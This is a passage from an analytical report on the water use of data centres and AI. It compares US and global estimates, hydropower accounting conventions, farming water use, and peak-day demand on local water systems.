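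The laboratory's figure for direct water use, 66 billion litres, is higher than its own inputs imply. At the average PUE of 1.4, computing equipment used about 126 of the 176 TWh. Multiplying 126 TWh by the average WUE of 0.36 litres per kWh gives 45 billion litres. Multiplying WUE by all the electricity, including the part used for cooling, gives a total close to the published one. Han and colleagues also got lower totals when they recalculated the laboratory's later projections using the standard definition of WUE.

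But 0.36 may be too low. The laboratory assumed that many hyperscale sites cool with outdoor air for most of the year and seldom add water to it. The 2024 report acknowledges that some operators of similar systems disclose 0.1–0.3 litres per kWh, much more than the simulations gave. Han and colleagues derived a higher average from company disclosures, and their estimates for 2024 imply that hyperscale and colocation sites consumed roughly 73–85 billion litres. The laboratory's estimate of 66 billion for 2023 is therefore reasonable, even if it results from two errors that offset each other.

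In June 2026 the laboratory updated its electricity forecast but not its water estimates. Smith and colleagues expect US data centres to use 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh, and mention water only as a possible constraint for future research to examine. They also slightly reduced their electricity estimates for past years, which would lower the 2023 water totals by a few per cent.

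The new forecast does not include water use, so it has to be calculated. Smith and colleagues project an average PUE of 1.36 in 2030, which leaves 477 TWh for computing. If data centres used the 0.45–0.48 litres per kWh that the laboratory projected for 2028, US sites would consume 215–230 billion litres on site in 2030, more than three times the 2023 figure.

### Projections to 2030

Han and colleagues projected direct water use from 2024 to 2030. They took growth rates for computing from the laboratory's 2024 report, extended them by two years, and multiplied the resulting electricity use by the water use per kWh that companies had disclosed. If that ratio stays at its 2024 level, US data centres will withdraw 80–150 billion gallons (300–570 billion litres) and consume 60–110 billion gallons (230–420 billion litres) in 2030. The low and high ends reflect slower and faster growth in computing.

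These withdrawals would equal 0.6–1.1% of what US public water systems now withdraw, and the consumption would equal 4–7% of what those systems' customers now consume. The consumption share is larger because data centres evaporate about three quarters of the water they take in, while the systems' customers on average consume 12% and return the rest.

In the optimistic case, water use per kWh (WUE) falls by 10% a year, or 47% over six years, and withdrawals in 2030 come to about 43–78 billion gallons. This is still well above the model's 2024 estimate of 25–29 billion gallons, because computing grows faster than water efficiency improves.

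For their projections, Han and colleagues used reports from companies that run about 86% of US hyperscale computing but only 22% of colocation computing, even though colocation accounts for more than half of the projected water use. The growth rates look more reliable. Extended to 2030, they imply total electricity use of about 415–935 TWh, and the laboratory's new figure of 649 TWh is near the middle of that range.

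The choice of WUE affects the estimates at least as much as the growth rate does. Using the same growth rates, Han and colleagues also tried the laboratory's modelled values, which give withdrawals of about 65–124 billion gallons in 2030. Values from another academic model give 219–389 billion. The laboratory expects average WUE to rise to 0.45–0.48 litres per kWh in 2028, whereas Han and colleagues assume in their moderate case that it falls by 5% a year, to 0.43 in 2030. The results are close because the laboratory starts from a much lower value.

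### A global estimate for AI

All these totals include ordinary computing such as web hosting and data storage. AI's share is difficult to separate because operators' environmental reports don't distinguish it from other work. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (De Vries-Gao, 2025) therefore estimates AI's electricity use and applies water intensities for data centres in general. The resulting estimate of AI's global water footprint in 2025 is 312.5–764.6 billion litres, including water used to generate electricity.

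The top of both the water range and the carbon range is about 2.4 times the bottom. The ranges therefore appear to reflect only uncertainty about how much electricity AI used, since the two ratios would probably differ if water and carbon per kWh had varied separately. The true uncertainty about AI's water use is wider, because an AI hall with dry coolers on a grid dominated by wind and gas can use far less water per kWh than the average data centre.

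| Estimate | Place and year | What it counts | Billion litres a year | Billion US gallons a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* | US, 2023 | Direct consumption | 66 | 17 |
| *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* | US, 2023 | Indirect consumption | nearly 800 | about 210 |
| Han and colleagues, constant WUE | US, 2030 | Direct withdrawal | 300–570 | 80–150 |
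| Han and colleagues, constant WUE | US, 2030 | Direct consumption | 230–420 | 60–110 |
| Han and colleagues, optimistic case | US, 2030 | Direct withdrawal | 160–300 | 43–78 |
| De Vries-Gao | World, 2025, AI only | Direct and indirect | 313–765 | 83–202 |

The estimate of 66 billion litres for 2023 counts water consumption, while the estimate of 570 billion litres for 2030 counts withdrawal and assumes the fastest growth in computing. Comparing the two directly would misleadingly suggest almost ninefold growth.

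### How two estimates can differ by a factor of 24

Masanet calculated total US data-centre water consumption in 2030 twice, using the lowest and the highest inputs from recent studies, to show how widely estimates can vary. The figures for IT electricity came from two scenarios by EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. The low inputs give about 400 billion litres and the high inputs about 9,700 billion, roughly 24 times as much.

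Each row below starts from the low estimate of 405 billion litres and replaces one input with its high value, to show which inputs account for the spread.

| Input changed | Low value | High value | New total (billion litres) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT electricity | 295 TWh | 612 TWh | 840 | 2.1 times |
| WUE (consumed) | 0.22 litres per kWh | 2.5 litres per kWh | 1,080 | 2.7 times |
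| PUE | 1.04 | 1.75 | 640 | 1.6 times |
| Water intensity of the grid | 1.11 litres per kWh | 7.6 litres per kWh | 2,400 | 5.9 times |
| All four | – | – | 9,670 | 24 times |

The water intensity of the grid matters most, although it does not depend on data-centre design. AI growth accounts for only a factor of two here, though it gets most of the public attention. It could account for more, since published forecasts of US data-centre electricity use in 2030 range from 235 TWh to over 1,000 TWh.

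The high end of the range is less credible than the low end. Its WUE, PUE and grid values come from a forecast by Jha, Jha and Islam (2025), who took them from Berkeley Lab's 2016 report. The WUE of 2.5 assumes that most racks in 2030 will still be air-cooled, with water evaporated outdoors. The grid value originated in a 2003 paper using data from 1995–2000, before gas, wind and solar power had replaced much of the country's coal. Masanet gave this forecast the lowest score for how well its WUE, PUE and grid values represent the sites and years it covers.

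The low WUE and PUE values come from Xiao and colleagues (2025), who assumed a large shift to advanced liquid cooling. Their study scored full marks on the same three tests, but the values describe a favourable scenario that may not happen. The low grid value excludes hydropower. A realistic estimate for 2030 should therefore be above the low end, but there is little reason to take the high end seriously.

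Masanet, who also worked on the laboratory's 2024 report, scored all 31 studies in this way. About 80% of those that needed a WUE used one that didn't clearly match their sites, region or period. More than a third of the studies of direct water use divided that use by a site's total electricity instead of its IT electricity, so their values are hard to compare with an ordinary WUE. Forty percent of the studies of indirect water use didn't disclose the PUE they used.

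The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Of the 27 that estimated direct water, ten took their values from simulations derived from a single 2020 model, which Masanet helped to develop. Another ten relied on two estimates published in 2016. Only three used recent figures from operators or industry directories, and four gave no source. Studies that agree may therefore have used the same number.

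### How much water hydropower uses

Water evaporates from the reservoir behind a hydroelectric dam, even though the dam needs no cooling tower. How much of this loss to attribute to the electricity is partly a matter of convention, and that choice can determine the overall result of a water-use inventory.

If a hydroelectric reservoir loses 10 billion litres a year to evaporation and generates 0.1 TWh, its gross evaporation is 100 litres per kWh. This figure attributes all of the loss to electricity. But rivers, soil and plants in the valley were already losing water before the dam was built. If they lost 6 billion litres a year, the reservoir's net evaporation is 4 billion litres, or 40 litres per kWh. The reservoir may also store water for farms, prevent floods and attract holidaymakers. Splitting the net loss equally between these three purposes and electricity reduces the figure to 10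 litres per kWh.

The effect is even larger for US hydropower as a whole. Masanet cites a study that gives 84 litres per kWh if all of the gross evaporation is attributed to electricity, and 4.32 if electricity is assigned an equal share of the net evaporation. (The similarity between 4.32 and the laboratory's 4.52 litres per kWh is a coincidence, since the laboratory's figure is an average over all the power plants that supply data centres, not just hydropower.) One published method counts all the water that passes through the turbines as withdrawn, even though it flows on down the river, and its withdrawal values can be more than 1,000 times its consumption values for the same region.

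Even a small share of hydropower can change a grid's average water consumption. Suppose 6% of the electricity comes from hydropower, roughly the US share, and the other plants consume an average of 1.11 litres per kWh. The grid average is then 1.3 litres per kWh if hydropower consumes 4.32 litres per kWh, and 6.1 if it consumes 84. The data centre in the one-gigawatt example buys 7.1 TWh a year, so its indirect water consumption would be either 9 billion or 43 billion litres a year, depending only on which hydropower figure is used.

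The better convention depends on the question. A company choosing a cooling system, or a state deciding whether to allow a data centre, needs to know how much more water will evaporate as a result. A reservoir loses water from its surface whether or not a new data centre buys electricity, and the extra power will mostly have to come from other plants. A low value for hydropower therefore better reflects the effect of new demand. A high value is more useful for judging how much a region's power supply depends on water that could be lost in a drought.

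Of the studies that estimated indirect water use, 85% did not mention hydropower or explain how they accounted for it. The laboratory's 2024 report also received the lowest score on this point. Its indirect total of nearly 800 billion litres is therefore much less certain than its direct total.

### From national totals to local supply

Estimates based on almost any reasonable inputs show that US data centres consume tens of billions of litres of water a year on site, that the power stations supplying them consume more, and that on-site use is growing. Han and colleagues expect on-site use to keep growing even if each kWh of computing needs little more than half as much water in 2030 as in 2024. The same calculations show that using less electricity for computing, cooling that evaporates less water, and power plants that need less water could slow growth in water use.

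Adding direct and indirect water into one total also hides differences in source and payment that matter to communities and operators. Most data centres use public drinking water supplies, while power stations mostly use non-drinkable water, often from a different river basin. Operators pay for a data centre's own water directly, but the price of electricity already includes any cost of water at the power station. Adding an indirect water charge to the 8.34 cents per kWh in the one-gigawatt example would therefore count that cost twice.

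A national total also can't show whether a particular town has enough water, especially on a hot day. Only four of the 31 studies in Masanet's review linked water use to particular sources, even loosely, and only one, by Han and colleagues, estimated how much capacity data centres need on the day of highest demand. Assessing whether a town has enough water requires records from individual sites and water companies.

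### Water per query

Water use per query is a data centre's water use divided by the number of questions its AI models answer. The best-known recent estimate comes from Google's study *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It estimated that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. The electricity figure covers the AI chips, the machines around them, idle spare servers and cooling, but the water figure covers only water consumed at data centres.

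Google's estimate for a median text prompt leaves out the water used to generate the electricity. Adding that water, at 1.11 to 4.52 litres per kWh, brings the total to between 0.5 and 1.3 millilitres per prompt. The estimate also excludes training the model and making the chips, and it doesn't show how much water is needed to generate a video or complete a long programming task.

The claim that a chatbot uses "a bottle of water per conversation" goes back to *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, which Li, Yang and colleagues first posted in 2023. They estimated that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, consumed half a litre for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses, depending on where and when it ran. At 10–50 millilitres per response, only a long conversation would use a bottle. Most of that water evaporated at power stations, which Google's water figure excludes. Li and colleagues also assumed that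 each response used about 4 watt-hours, roughly 17 times Google's energy figure for a median prompt.

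## How the water compares with farming

Farming uses more water than any other human activity, so people who think concern about data centres is exaggerated usually compare their water use with farming's. The comparison is easy to get wrong because crops consume most of the water farmers withdraw, while power stations return nearly all of what they withdraw.

### Crops and data centres in the United States

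In *Water Use Across the Conterminous United States, Water Years 2010–20* (2025), the US Geological Survey uses models to estimate that irrigated crops in the 48 adjoining states consumed an average of 75.7 billion US gallons of water a day, or about 105 trillion litres a year. Berkeley Lab estimates that US data centres consumed 66 billion litres on site in 2023, or 0.06% of that amount.

The irrigation and data-centre figures are for different years, but this hardly affects the comparison. Farmers withdrew 125 billion gallons a day for irrigation in 2012 and 90 billion in 2019. The difference, about 48 trillion litres a year, is more than 80 times the highest projection of what US data centres will withdraw on site in 2030.

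Data centres' share is larger and less certain when it includes the water that evaporates in generating their electricity. Adding the laboratory's estimate of this indirect use, nearly 800 billion litres, brings their total to 0.8% of what crops consume. Much of the indirect use is probably evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, which USGS leaves out. USGS estimates that the country's thermoelectric plants, which mostly boil water to drive steam turbines, consume 2.9 billion gallons of fresh water a day, or 4 trillion litres a year. Data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, as Han and colleagues note, so a proportional share of the plants' water is about 180 billion litres. That brings direct and indirect consumption to roughly 240 billion litres, or 0.2% of what crops consume. The lower figure is the fairer comparison because USGS models irrigation at the field, and so doesn't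 count evaporation from the reservoirs that store water for crops.

Power plants withdraw 82.7 billion gallons of fresh water and 21.2 billion gallons of salt water a day, which together nearly equal the 105.5 billion that farmers withdraw for crops. But crops consume 72% of that water, while power plants consume only 4% of the fresh water they withdraw.

| What the comparison counts | Data centres (billion litres a year) | Irrigated crops (billion litres a year) | Data centres as a share of crops |
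|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption on site, 2023 | 66 | 105,000 | 0.06% |
| Consumption on site and at thermoelectric plants, 2023 | about 240 | 105,000 | 0.2% |
| Consumption on site and for all electricity (Berkeley Lab), 2023 | about 870 | 105,000 | 0.8% |
| Consumption on site, 2030 (Han and colleagues, constant WUE) | 230–420 | 105,000 | 0.2–0.4% |
| Withdrawal on site, 2024 | 95–110 | 146,000 | 0.07% |
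| Withdrawal on site and at thermoelectric plants | about 5,100 | 146,000 | 3.5% |

Measuring withdrawal instead of consumption raises the combined share from 0.2% to 3.5%, although no more water is lost. The withdrawal share is probably lower now, because power plants' freshwater withdrawals fell by 40% between 2010 and 2020. Nearly all of these withdrawals take place in the wetter eastern half of the country, far from most irrigated land.

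USDA Economic Research Service's *Irrigation & Water Use* puts irrigation at 47% of US freshwater withdrawals. The true figure is closer to 42%, because the 47% is crop irrigation's share of only the three uses that USGS models, and these leave out about a tenth of all withdrawals.

### The same comparison worldwide

The world withdrew 3,855 cubic kilometres (3,855 trillion litres) of fresh water in 2022, and 71% of it went to agriculture, according to *AQUASTAT Water Data Snapshot 2025* (Hernández Lagana and Mejias Moreno, 2025). The figures come from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which received only 63 replies to 153 questionnaires and filled the gaps with official statistics and statistical estimates.

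Privette's *AI and Water* cites International Energy Agency estimates that data centres and the power generation that supplies them withdraw just over 9 trillion litres of water a year and consume 560 billion. The withdrawals equal about 0.3% of farming's. FAO's *The State of the World's Land and Water Resources* (2025) estimates that irrigated land loses 1,285 cubic kilometres a year to evaporation and through the leaves of plants, so the 560 billion litres equal about 0.04% of farming's consumption on irrigated land. If the 1,285 includes rain that fell on the fields, the percentage is somewhat higher when compared with irrigation water alone.

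Privette gives a much larger figure for farming's consumption, 2,500 to 3,100 trillion litres a year. This is probably a figure for withdrawals, because FAO's estimate of agricultural withdrawals, about 2,750 trillion, is in the middle of that range. The IEA's global total for data centres is smaller than Berkeley Lab's total for the US alone. The most likely explanation is again how the laboratory treats reservoirs.

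### One campus in acres

If the example one-gigawatt campus consumes 1 litre of water per kWh of computing, it evaporates 6.2 million cubic metres a year. That is about 5,000 acre-feet, the unit American farmers use to measure water. An acre-foot is the volume needed to cover an acre (0.4 hectares) to a depth of one foot, or about 1,233 cubic metres.

The equivalent area of farmland depends on the crop. Andy Masley, a blogger who argues that AI's water use is not a serious problem, equates 150 million gallons a day with 260 square miles of irrigated corn. That is almost exactly 1 acre-foot per acre, so the campus would consume as much water as 5,000 acres of irrigated corn.

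Alfalfa, a hay crop grown mainly to feed cattle, has a long season in the deserts of Arizona and southern California and needs far more water per acre. The table assumes that a desert field consumes 5 feet of water a year, but also gives results for 4 to 6 feet because the amount varies with climate and the number of cuttings.

| Water the campus consumes per kWh | Million cubic metres a year | Acre-feet a year | Acres of corn at 1 foot | Acres of desert alfalfa at 5 feet (range for 4–6) |
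|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 litres | 0.62 | 500 | 500 | 100 (80–130) |
| 1 litre | 6.2 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 (840–1,260) |
| 1.4 litres | 8.7 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 1,400 (1,170–1,760) |

A thousand acres is about 1.6 square miles. The top row represents a campus that evaporates water only on the hottest days, and the bottom row represents one that relies on cooling towers nearly all year.

Hay is a useful comparison because the US irrigates so much of it. Ruess, Konar and Wanders (2023), in *Irrigation by Crop in the Continental United States From 2008 to 2020*, used a global water model to estimate irrigation for 20 crops and crop groups. Alfalfa and other hay received the most, with 33 cubic kilometres a year from rivers and lakes and 13 from wells. The total is about a third of all crop irrigation and more than 400 times what US data centres withdrew on site in 2024. Hay irrigation removes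 10 cubic kilometres more groundwater a year than rain replaces, which is about 100 times data centres' on-site withdrawals from all sources.

Golf courses in Maricopa County, Arizona, the desert county that includes Phoenix, consumed 87 million gallons of water a day in 2015, according to USGS. The one-gigawatt example campus would consume 4.5 million gallons a day at 1 litre per kWh, so the golf courses consumed about as much as 19 such campuses.

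Existing data centres in Arizona use much less than that. Masley cites an estimate by Circle of Blue, a non-profit news and research organisation, that together they would use 905 million gallons in 2025. The one-gigawatt example alone would use 1.6 billion gallons a year at 1 litre per kWh, or 164 million at 0.1 litres. A county could therefore badly underestimate a proposed campus's water use if it looks only at its existing data centres and doesn't ask how the new one will be cooled.

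### Output per cubic metre

Economists compare how industries use water by dividing each industry's value added (its sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) by the water it withdraws. Hernández Lagana and Mejias Moreno report that the world average in 2022 was $0.69 per cubic metre in agriculture, $38 in industry and $114 in services.

If customers of the one-gigawatt campus in the example pay just enough to cover its yearly cost of $8.5 billion, its value added is $7.8 billion after subtracting about $0.7 billion for electricity and other running costs. If the campus takes in 1 litre of water per kWh, its value added is about $1,260 per cubic metre of water, 1,800 times the average for agriculture.

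This comparison favours the campus, because most of the money pays for chips that other companies made elsewhere, with their own water. Leaving out the $6.2 billion a year for servers and networking reduces the result to about $260 per cubic metre. Adding the highest estimate of the water used to generate the campus's electricity, 43 billion litres a year, lowers it to about $33. That is still nearly 50 times the figure for the average farm.

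Alfalfa earns less per cubic metre of water than the farming average. An acre of desert alfalfa that yields 8 tons, sold at an assumed $200 a ton, brings in $1,600 from 5 acre-feet of water, or $0.26 per cubic metre before subtracting the farmer's costs. A data centre that pays the average commercial price for treated water, $5.56 per thousand gallons, pays $1.47 per cubic metre, nearly six times as much.

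A company short of water could therefore easily afford to pay a farmer to stop irrigating. Replacing all the sales from 1,000 acres of this alfalfa would cost $1.6 million a year, or 0.02% of the yearly cost of the campus. A typical data centre consumes 74% of the water it withdraws, close to the 72% for crops, so the swap would return a similar amount to rivers and aquifers, though perhaps in a different place.

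The main obstacles are legal and physical. Water in an irrigation canal is untreated and may be far from the site, and the right to use it may be hard to transfer. Han and colleagues found that data centres rarely draw on their own wells or nearby rivers, and that doing so requires environmental reviews and approval of water rights.

Masley describes pipelines around Umatilla and Hermiston, Oregon, that carry used cooling water from data centres to local farmers free of charge. Amazon's cloud division helped to set them up. The scheme returns "up to ~96%" of the cooling water. This presumably means 96% of the water left after evaporation, since no ordinary cooling tower returns nearly all the water it takes in.

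Output per cubic metre is a poor guide to what a region loses when its farms lose irrigation water. FAO estimates that irrigated land makes up 22.5% of the world's cropland but produces 48% of its crops by value. Taking water from irrigation therefore reduces output per acre by more than the average for farmland suggests. Losing 1,000 acres of hay would hardly affect the national food supply, but it could matter a great deal to the people who work on that land or sell supplies to its owner.

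The gains may also go to other people. Much of the campus's value added pays for chips or goes to investors, who may live far away, and, as Masley acknowledges, data centres create few permanent jobs. However, he calculates that data centres in Maricopa County generate 50 times as much tax revenue per gallon of water as golf courses, which is a good reason for a dry county to prefer them to golf. Whether residents benefit still depends on the company's tax breaks, how the county spends the money, and who pays for new water pipes.

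### Masley's case that the issue is overblown

According to Masley, all US data centres consumed 200 to 250 million gallons of water a day in 2023, including water for their electricity, or about 0.2% of US freshwater consumption. On-site consumption was about 0.04% of the US total, and AI accounted for roughly a fifth of that on-site share. Masley found only one place, Newton County in Georgia, where data centres had helped to raise the cost of water, and other causes contributed there. Masley also puts the water used for an average American's food, goods and electricity at 422 gallons a day, as much as 800,000 chatbot prompts at 2 millilitres each.

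Masley concludes that data centres need the same careful planning as factories, but that their water use is not a national emergency or a reason for a boycott. Masley also argues that objecting to any new industry in a dry region amounts to objecting to cities in the desert.

The national figures hold up well. Masley's total for direct and indirect water is equivalent to 276–345 billion litres a year, not far above the 240 billion calculated from the USGS data. To work out percentages, Masley divides by 132 billion gallons a day, whereas USGS estimates 83 billion for crops, public supply and thermoelectric power combined. Using the USGS figure raises the on-site share from 0.04% to 0.06%, which doesn't affect the argument. Some of the comparisons with other industries are weaker. The chart compares data centres' water consumption with figures for steel and mining that, according to notes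 Masley has added, are withdrawals.

### Treated and untreated water

Critics reply that farms and data centres mostly use different kinds of water. Farmers take untreated water from rivers, canals and wells, while data centres mostly buy drinking water. Cooley and Shimabuku compiled records for 65 large sites and found that 76% of the 11 billion gallons those sites withdrew was drinking water. The rest included recycled water and seawater.

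Customers of US public water systems consume 4.2 billion gallons a day, an eighteenth of what crops consume. The water that data centres consumed on site in 2023 equalled 0.06% of crop consumption, but it would have made up about 1.1% of public-system consumption if it had all come from those systems. Their share of public-system consumption could reach 4–7% by 2030, according to projections by Han and colleagues.

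Masley argues that treating the water is cheap. If AI data centres use 100 million gallons of drinking water a day in 2030, treating it at about $1 per thousand gallons would cost $100,000 a day. If households paid all of that, their water bills would rise by about 0.04%. A large new customer can lower the price for everyone else, because it helps pay for pipes and treatment works whose costs change little with the amount of water supplied. Masley cites research finding that a 1% increase in a water company's output lowers its cost per unit by 0.16%.

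Masley distinguishes between places that lack raw water and places that have enough raw water but lack the capacity to treat it. In the second kind of place, revenue from extra demand should pay for larger treatment plants. Masley found few examples of towns with plenty of raw water where commercial demand had raised water prices for households.

The dollar of treatment cost doesn't include the cost of building new works, however. The economies of scale apply most clearly while a water company has spare capacity. Once that runs out, the next large customer may require a new reservoir or pipeline that takes years to build. Han and colleagues argue that many American systems are already short of capacity on hot days.

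The reply about drinking water therefore shows that farming is a poor yardstick for data centres' demand on a town's water supply. A nearby hay field may consume more water than a data centre without using any of the capacity of the town's treatment works. The reply does not refute Masley's claim about the national total, since 1% of the water consumed from public supplies is still a small share.

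### Small national shares and large local ones

No pipeline network connects the country's water systems the way power lines connect its grids, so spare water in one state is of little use in another. In the region USGS calls the Southwest Desert, crops consume 4.3 billion gallons a day and customers of public water systems consume 292 million. The one-gigawatt example, at 1 litre per kWh, would consume about 0.1% as much water as the crops, or 1.5% as much as the public water customers. Ten such campuses on public supplies would raise consumption from those supplies by 15%. The share can be far larger in a small town. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google took about 29% of the city's water in 2021, according to Privette.

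More data centres may soon be located among farms and small water systems. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Pew Research Center analysis in which 87% of existing US data centres were in urban areas but more than two thirds of planned ones were in rural areas. They also cite a Bloomberg analysis that placed two thirds of data centres built or in development since 2022 in areas of high water stress. Masley disputes Bloomberg's map because it marks Northern Virginia as highly stressed, a rating that other information about the area doesn't support.

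Data centres' water use is concentrated in particular places, so a small national share doesn't mean that a particular town has nothing to worry about. Masley's separate claim that data centres have so far done little harm to local supplies could still be true. In The Dalles, for example, Google committed $28.5 million to upgrading the water system. If data centres use a large share of a town's water, its records are worth examining, but they may not show a shortage.

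### Growth

Masley expects data centres' on-site water consumption to triple to 150 million gallons a day by 2030. Han and colleagues' projection is equivalent to about 165–300 million gallons a day if water use per kWh stays constant. Even at the top of that range, twice Masley's figure, data centres would consume at most 0.4% as much water as crops. To reach 1%, on-site consumption would have to grow to 16 times its 2023 level. Fast growth is therefore a weak objection to the national comparison with farming this decade, though it does mean that figures for any single state quickly go out of date.

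Texas is an example of how uncertain the state figures are. *Water Use Requirements for Data Centers in Texas*, a white paper from COMPASS, a research consortium at the University of Texas at Austin, puts data centres' water use in 2025 at 5 billion gallons, including water for electricity, or 0.4% of the state's water use. Elsewhere it puts cooling alone at 50 billion gallons for the same year. It also repeats a forecast of 400 billion gallons for 2030, or 6.6% of the state's consumption.

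The forecast is hard to believe if it, too, covers only cooling. At the industry average that COMPASS uses, 0.48 gallons (1.8 litres) per kWh, data centres in Texas would have to use 833 TWh for computing to evaporate 400 billion gallons. Smith and colleagues expect data centres in the entire country to use only 649 TWh in 2030.

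## Site records: peak demand and the limits of local water systems

Statewide forecasts can be badly wrong, but some companies and water utilities publish measurements from individual sites. Han and colleagues gathered the 2024 disclosures of 12 data-centre companies, which they do not name. The five hyperscalers consumed between 0.10 and 1.36 litres of water per kWh of computing, and the seven colocation companies consumed between 0.06 and 1.28.

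The low end of the hyperscale range is more reliable than the high end. The company at 0.10 published its own North American ratio of 0.13 litres taken in per kWh, so Han and colleagues only had to assume that three quarters of this water evaporates. The company at 1.36 published worldwide volumes, so the researchers had to estimate its US share, its PUE and how much water its offices used. But the largest company in the group reports water use for each site, and its figure is 1.13, so hyperscalers do differ by a factor of about ten.

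### What company averages leave out

Newer reports show that the gap persists. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon's data centres took in 2.5 billion US gallons (9.5 billion litres) worldwide in 2025. That was 0.12 litres per kWh, down from 0.15 in 2024. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reported that Google consumed 10.9 billion gallons, 34% more than the year before. Google's electricity use grew by 37%, so its water use per kWh fell by about 2%. In Han and colleagues' more hopeful projections, water use per kWh falls by 5% or 10% a year. Amazon's fell faster than either rate, while Google's fell more slowly than both.

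Amazon's published total leaves out the sites it leases. Oladimeji (2026), in *Amazon Data Centers Consumed 2.5 Billion Gallons of Water in 2025*, notes that Amazon's cloud division leases about as much data-centre and office space as it owns. The total may therefore cover only about half of the division's space.

According to Latitude Media, only Google and Meta report water withdrawals for every municipality they operate in, and only once a data centre is running, which is too late to help a town council decide whether to approve the site. Brandon Oyer, who heads energy and water for Amazon's cloud division in the Americas, told Latitude Media that efficiency is the best measure and that total volumes are "just big numbers". Efficiency is a good way to compare cooling designs, but a water utility can't plan without also knowing how big the site is and how much water it will need on a hot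 day.

Annual averages can understate water use on hot days. One campus in Iowa consumed an average of 0.19 litres per kWh in 2022, but Han and colleagues estimate that it consumed about 0.86 litres per kWh on its hottest day.

### Sizing pipes for the hottest day

A water utility has to build treatment works, pumps and mains that can cope with the highest demand of the year. Planners measure how uneven a customer's demand is by its peaking factor, which is water use on the highest day of the year divided by average daily use:

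capacity needed = water taken in per year ÷ 365 × peaking factor

Other customers together typically have a peaking factor of 1.5 to 2.5. Data centres often reach 6 and sometimes exceed 10.

| Site or area | Cooling | Peaking factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre in Phoenix, Arizona | Cooling towers | 2.2 | Estimate from monthly records |
| Part of The Dalles, Oregon | Cooling towers | 2.2 | Measured, including other customers |
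| All data centres in Northern Virginia | Mixed | 3.5–3.7 | Estimate from utility data |
| One data centre in Iowa | Dry coolers with evaporation on hot days | 6.5 | Estimate from monthly records |
| Data centres served by Prince William Water, Virginia | Mixed | 10 | Measured in 2024 |
| One planned data centre in Wisconsin | Water for at most 480 hours a year | 30 | Planning documents |

For Phoenix and Iowa, Han and colleagues estimated demand on the highest day by multiplying the highest month in the records by 1.5, the minimum adjustment in California's regulations. The value for The Dalles is probably too low for the data centre itself, because customers with steadier demand share the same part of the network. Northern Virginia's combined factor is lower than Prince William's because hundreds of sites with different designs don't all peak at the same time.

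The peaking factor tends to be highest at sites that use the least water over the year. Suppose a 100 MW data centre runs at full load and uses 2.4 million kWh a day. With cooling towers, it might consume an average of 1.2 litres of water per kWh, and 2.5 times as much on the worst day. If three quarters of its intake evaporates, it takes in 4 litres per kWh on that day, or about 2.5 million gallons in total. With dry coolers and a water spray, it might consume an average of only 0.15 litres per kWh, but 6.5 times as much on the worst day. If the same share evaporates, it would take in about 0.8 million gallons that day. Compared with cooling towers, the spray system cuts yearly water use by seven eighths but reduces the capacity the town must provide by only two thirds.

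Han and colleagues conclude that a 100 MW site with evaporative cooling needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of water capacity a day. To get the lower figure, they round the result for the spray system up to 1 million gallons as a safety margin, then halve it because liquid-cooled chips tolerate warmer water. The halving is an assumption that has not yet been confirmed by any site record.

The upper figure looks high. Even with a chiller's heat to remove, a tower evaporates only about 1.9 litres per kWh, so a 100 MW site would take in 1.6 million gallons a day. Very dry air and a safety margin could explain the difference. Han and colleagues add that the need could exceed 5 million gallons a day in hot climates, since data centres in Arizona have recorded months above 9 litres per kWh. Removing the computers' heat can't evaporate nearly that much water. Such a figure might come from a nearly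 empty hall, where the water used is divided by very little computing energy.

Storage tanks can even out demand over a few hours, but heatwaves can last for weeks. A site that needs 1 million gallons a day would have to store 30 million to get through a hot month.

### How much capacity towns have to spare

The last national survey of spare capacity dates from 2006, when the EPA compared the design capacity of treatment works with their highest daily flow. The right-hand columns below use the survey's averages to estimate the largest data centre each system could supply.

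| People served | Average spare capacity (million gallons a day) | Largest site at 0.5 million gallons per 100 MW | Largest site at 2.5 million gallons per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,301–10,000 | 0.68 | 136 MW | 27 MW |
| 10,001–50,000 | 0.84 | 168 MW | 34 MW |
| 50,001–100,000 | 2.48 | 496 MW | 99 MW |
| 100,001–500,000 | 3.86 | 772 MW | 154 MW |
| Over 500,000 | 9.41 | 1,882 MW | 376 MW |

A campus with 1 GW of computing equipment would need 5 to 25 million gallons a day. Only the average system serving more than half a million people could supply that, and only near the bottom of the range. The survey is old, but Han and colleagues think the situation is similar or worse today, since utilities usually expand only in line with population. The table also counts only treatment capacity. A town with a large enough treatment works may still lack the mains, the sewers or the right to take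 more water from its river.

In Loudoun County, Virginia, one utility supplies water to data centres with a combined IT load of about 4 GW. On the highest day of 2024 they drew 10.9 million gallons, or 0.27 million per 100 MW, about half the lowest planning figure. Most of them use dry cooling, and Loudoun is good evidence that a water system can support a great deal of computing when most sites do. Han and colleagues estimate that if all the sites had relied on evaporation, they would have needed 20 to 50 million gallons of capacity. The utility had less than 30 million to spare in 2022, and Han and colleagues suspect that this limit partly explains why so many sites chose dry cooling.

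### Lebanon, Indiana

Meta broke ground on a 1 GW campus in Lebanon, Indiana, in February 2026. The city has allocated it 8 million gallons of water a day, more than three times what two Eli Lilly pharmaceutical plants in the same district will receive combined. But Meta (2026) expects the campus's closed-loop cooling system to use no water for most of the year.

A campus can use little water on average and still have a high peak demand. The agreement with the city gives an average demand of 4 million gallons a day, but Han and colleagues doubt that the campus will use so much. Meta's existing US sites take in 0.20 litres per kWh, and at that rate a campus running at a full gigawatt would need 1.27 million gallons on an average day. With a peak of about 8 million gallons a day, the peaking factor (peak demand divided by average demand) would then be at least 6.3.

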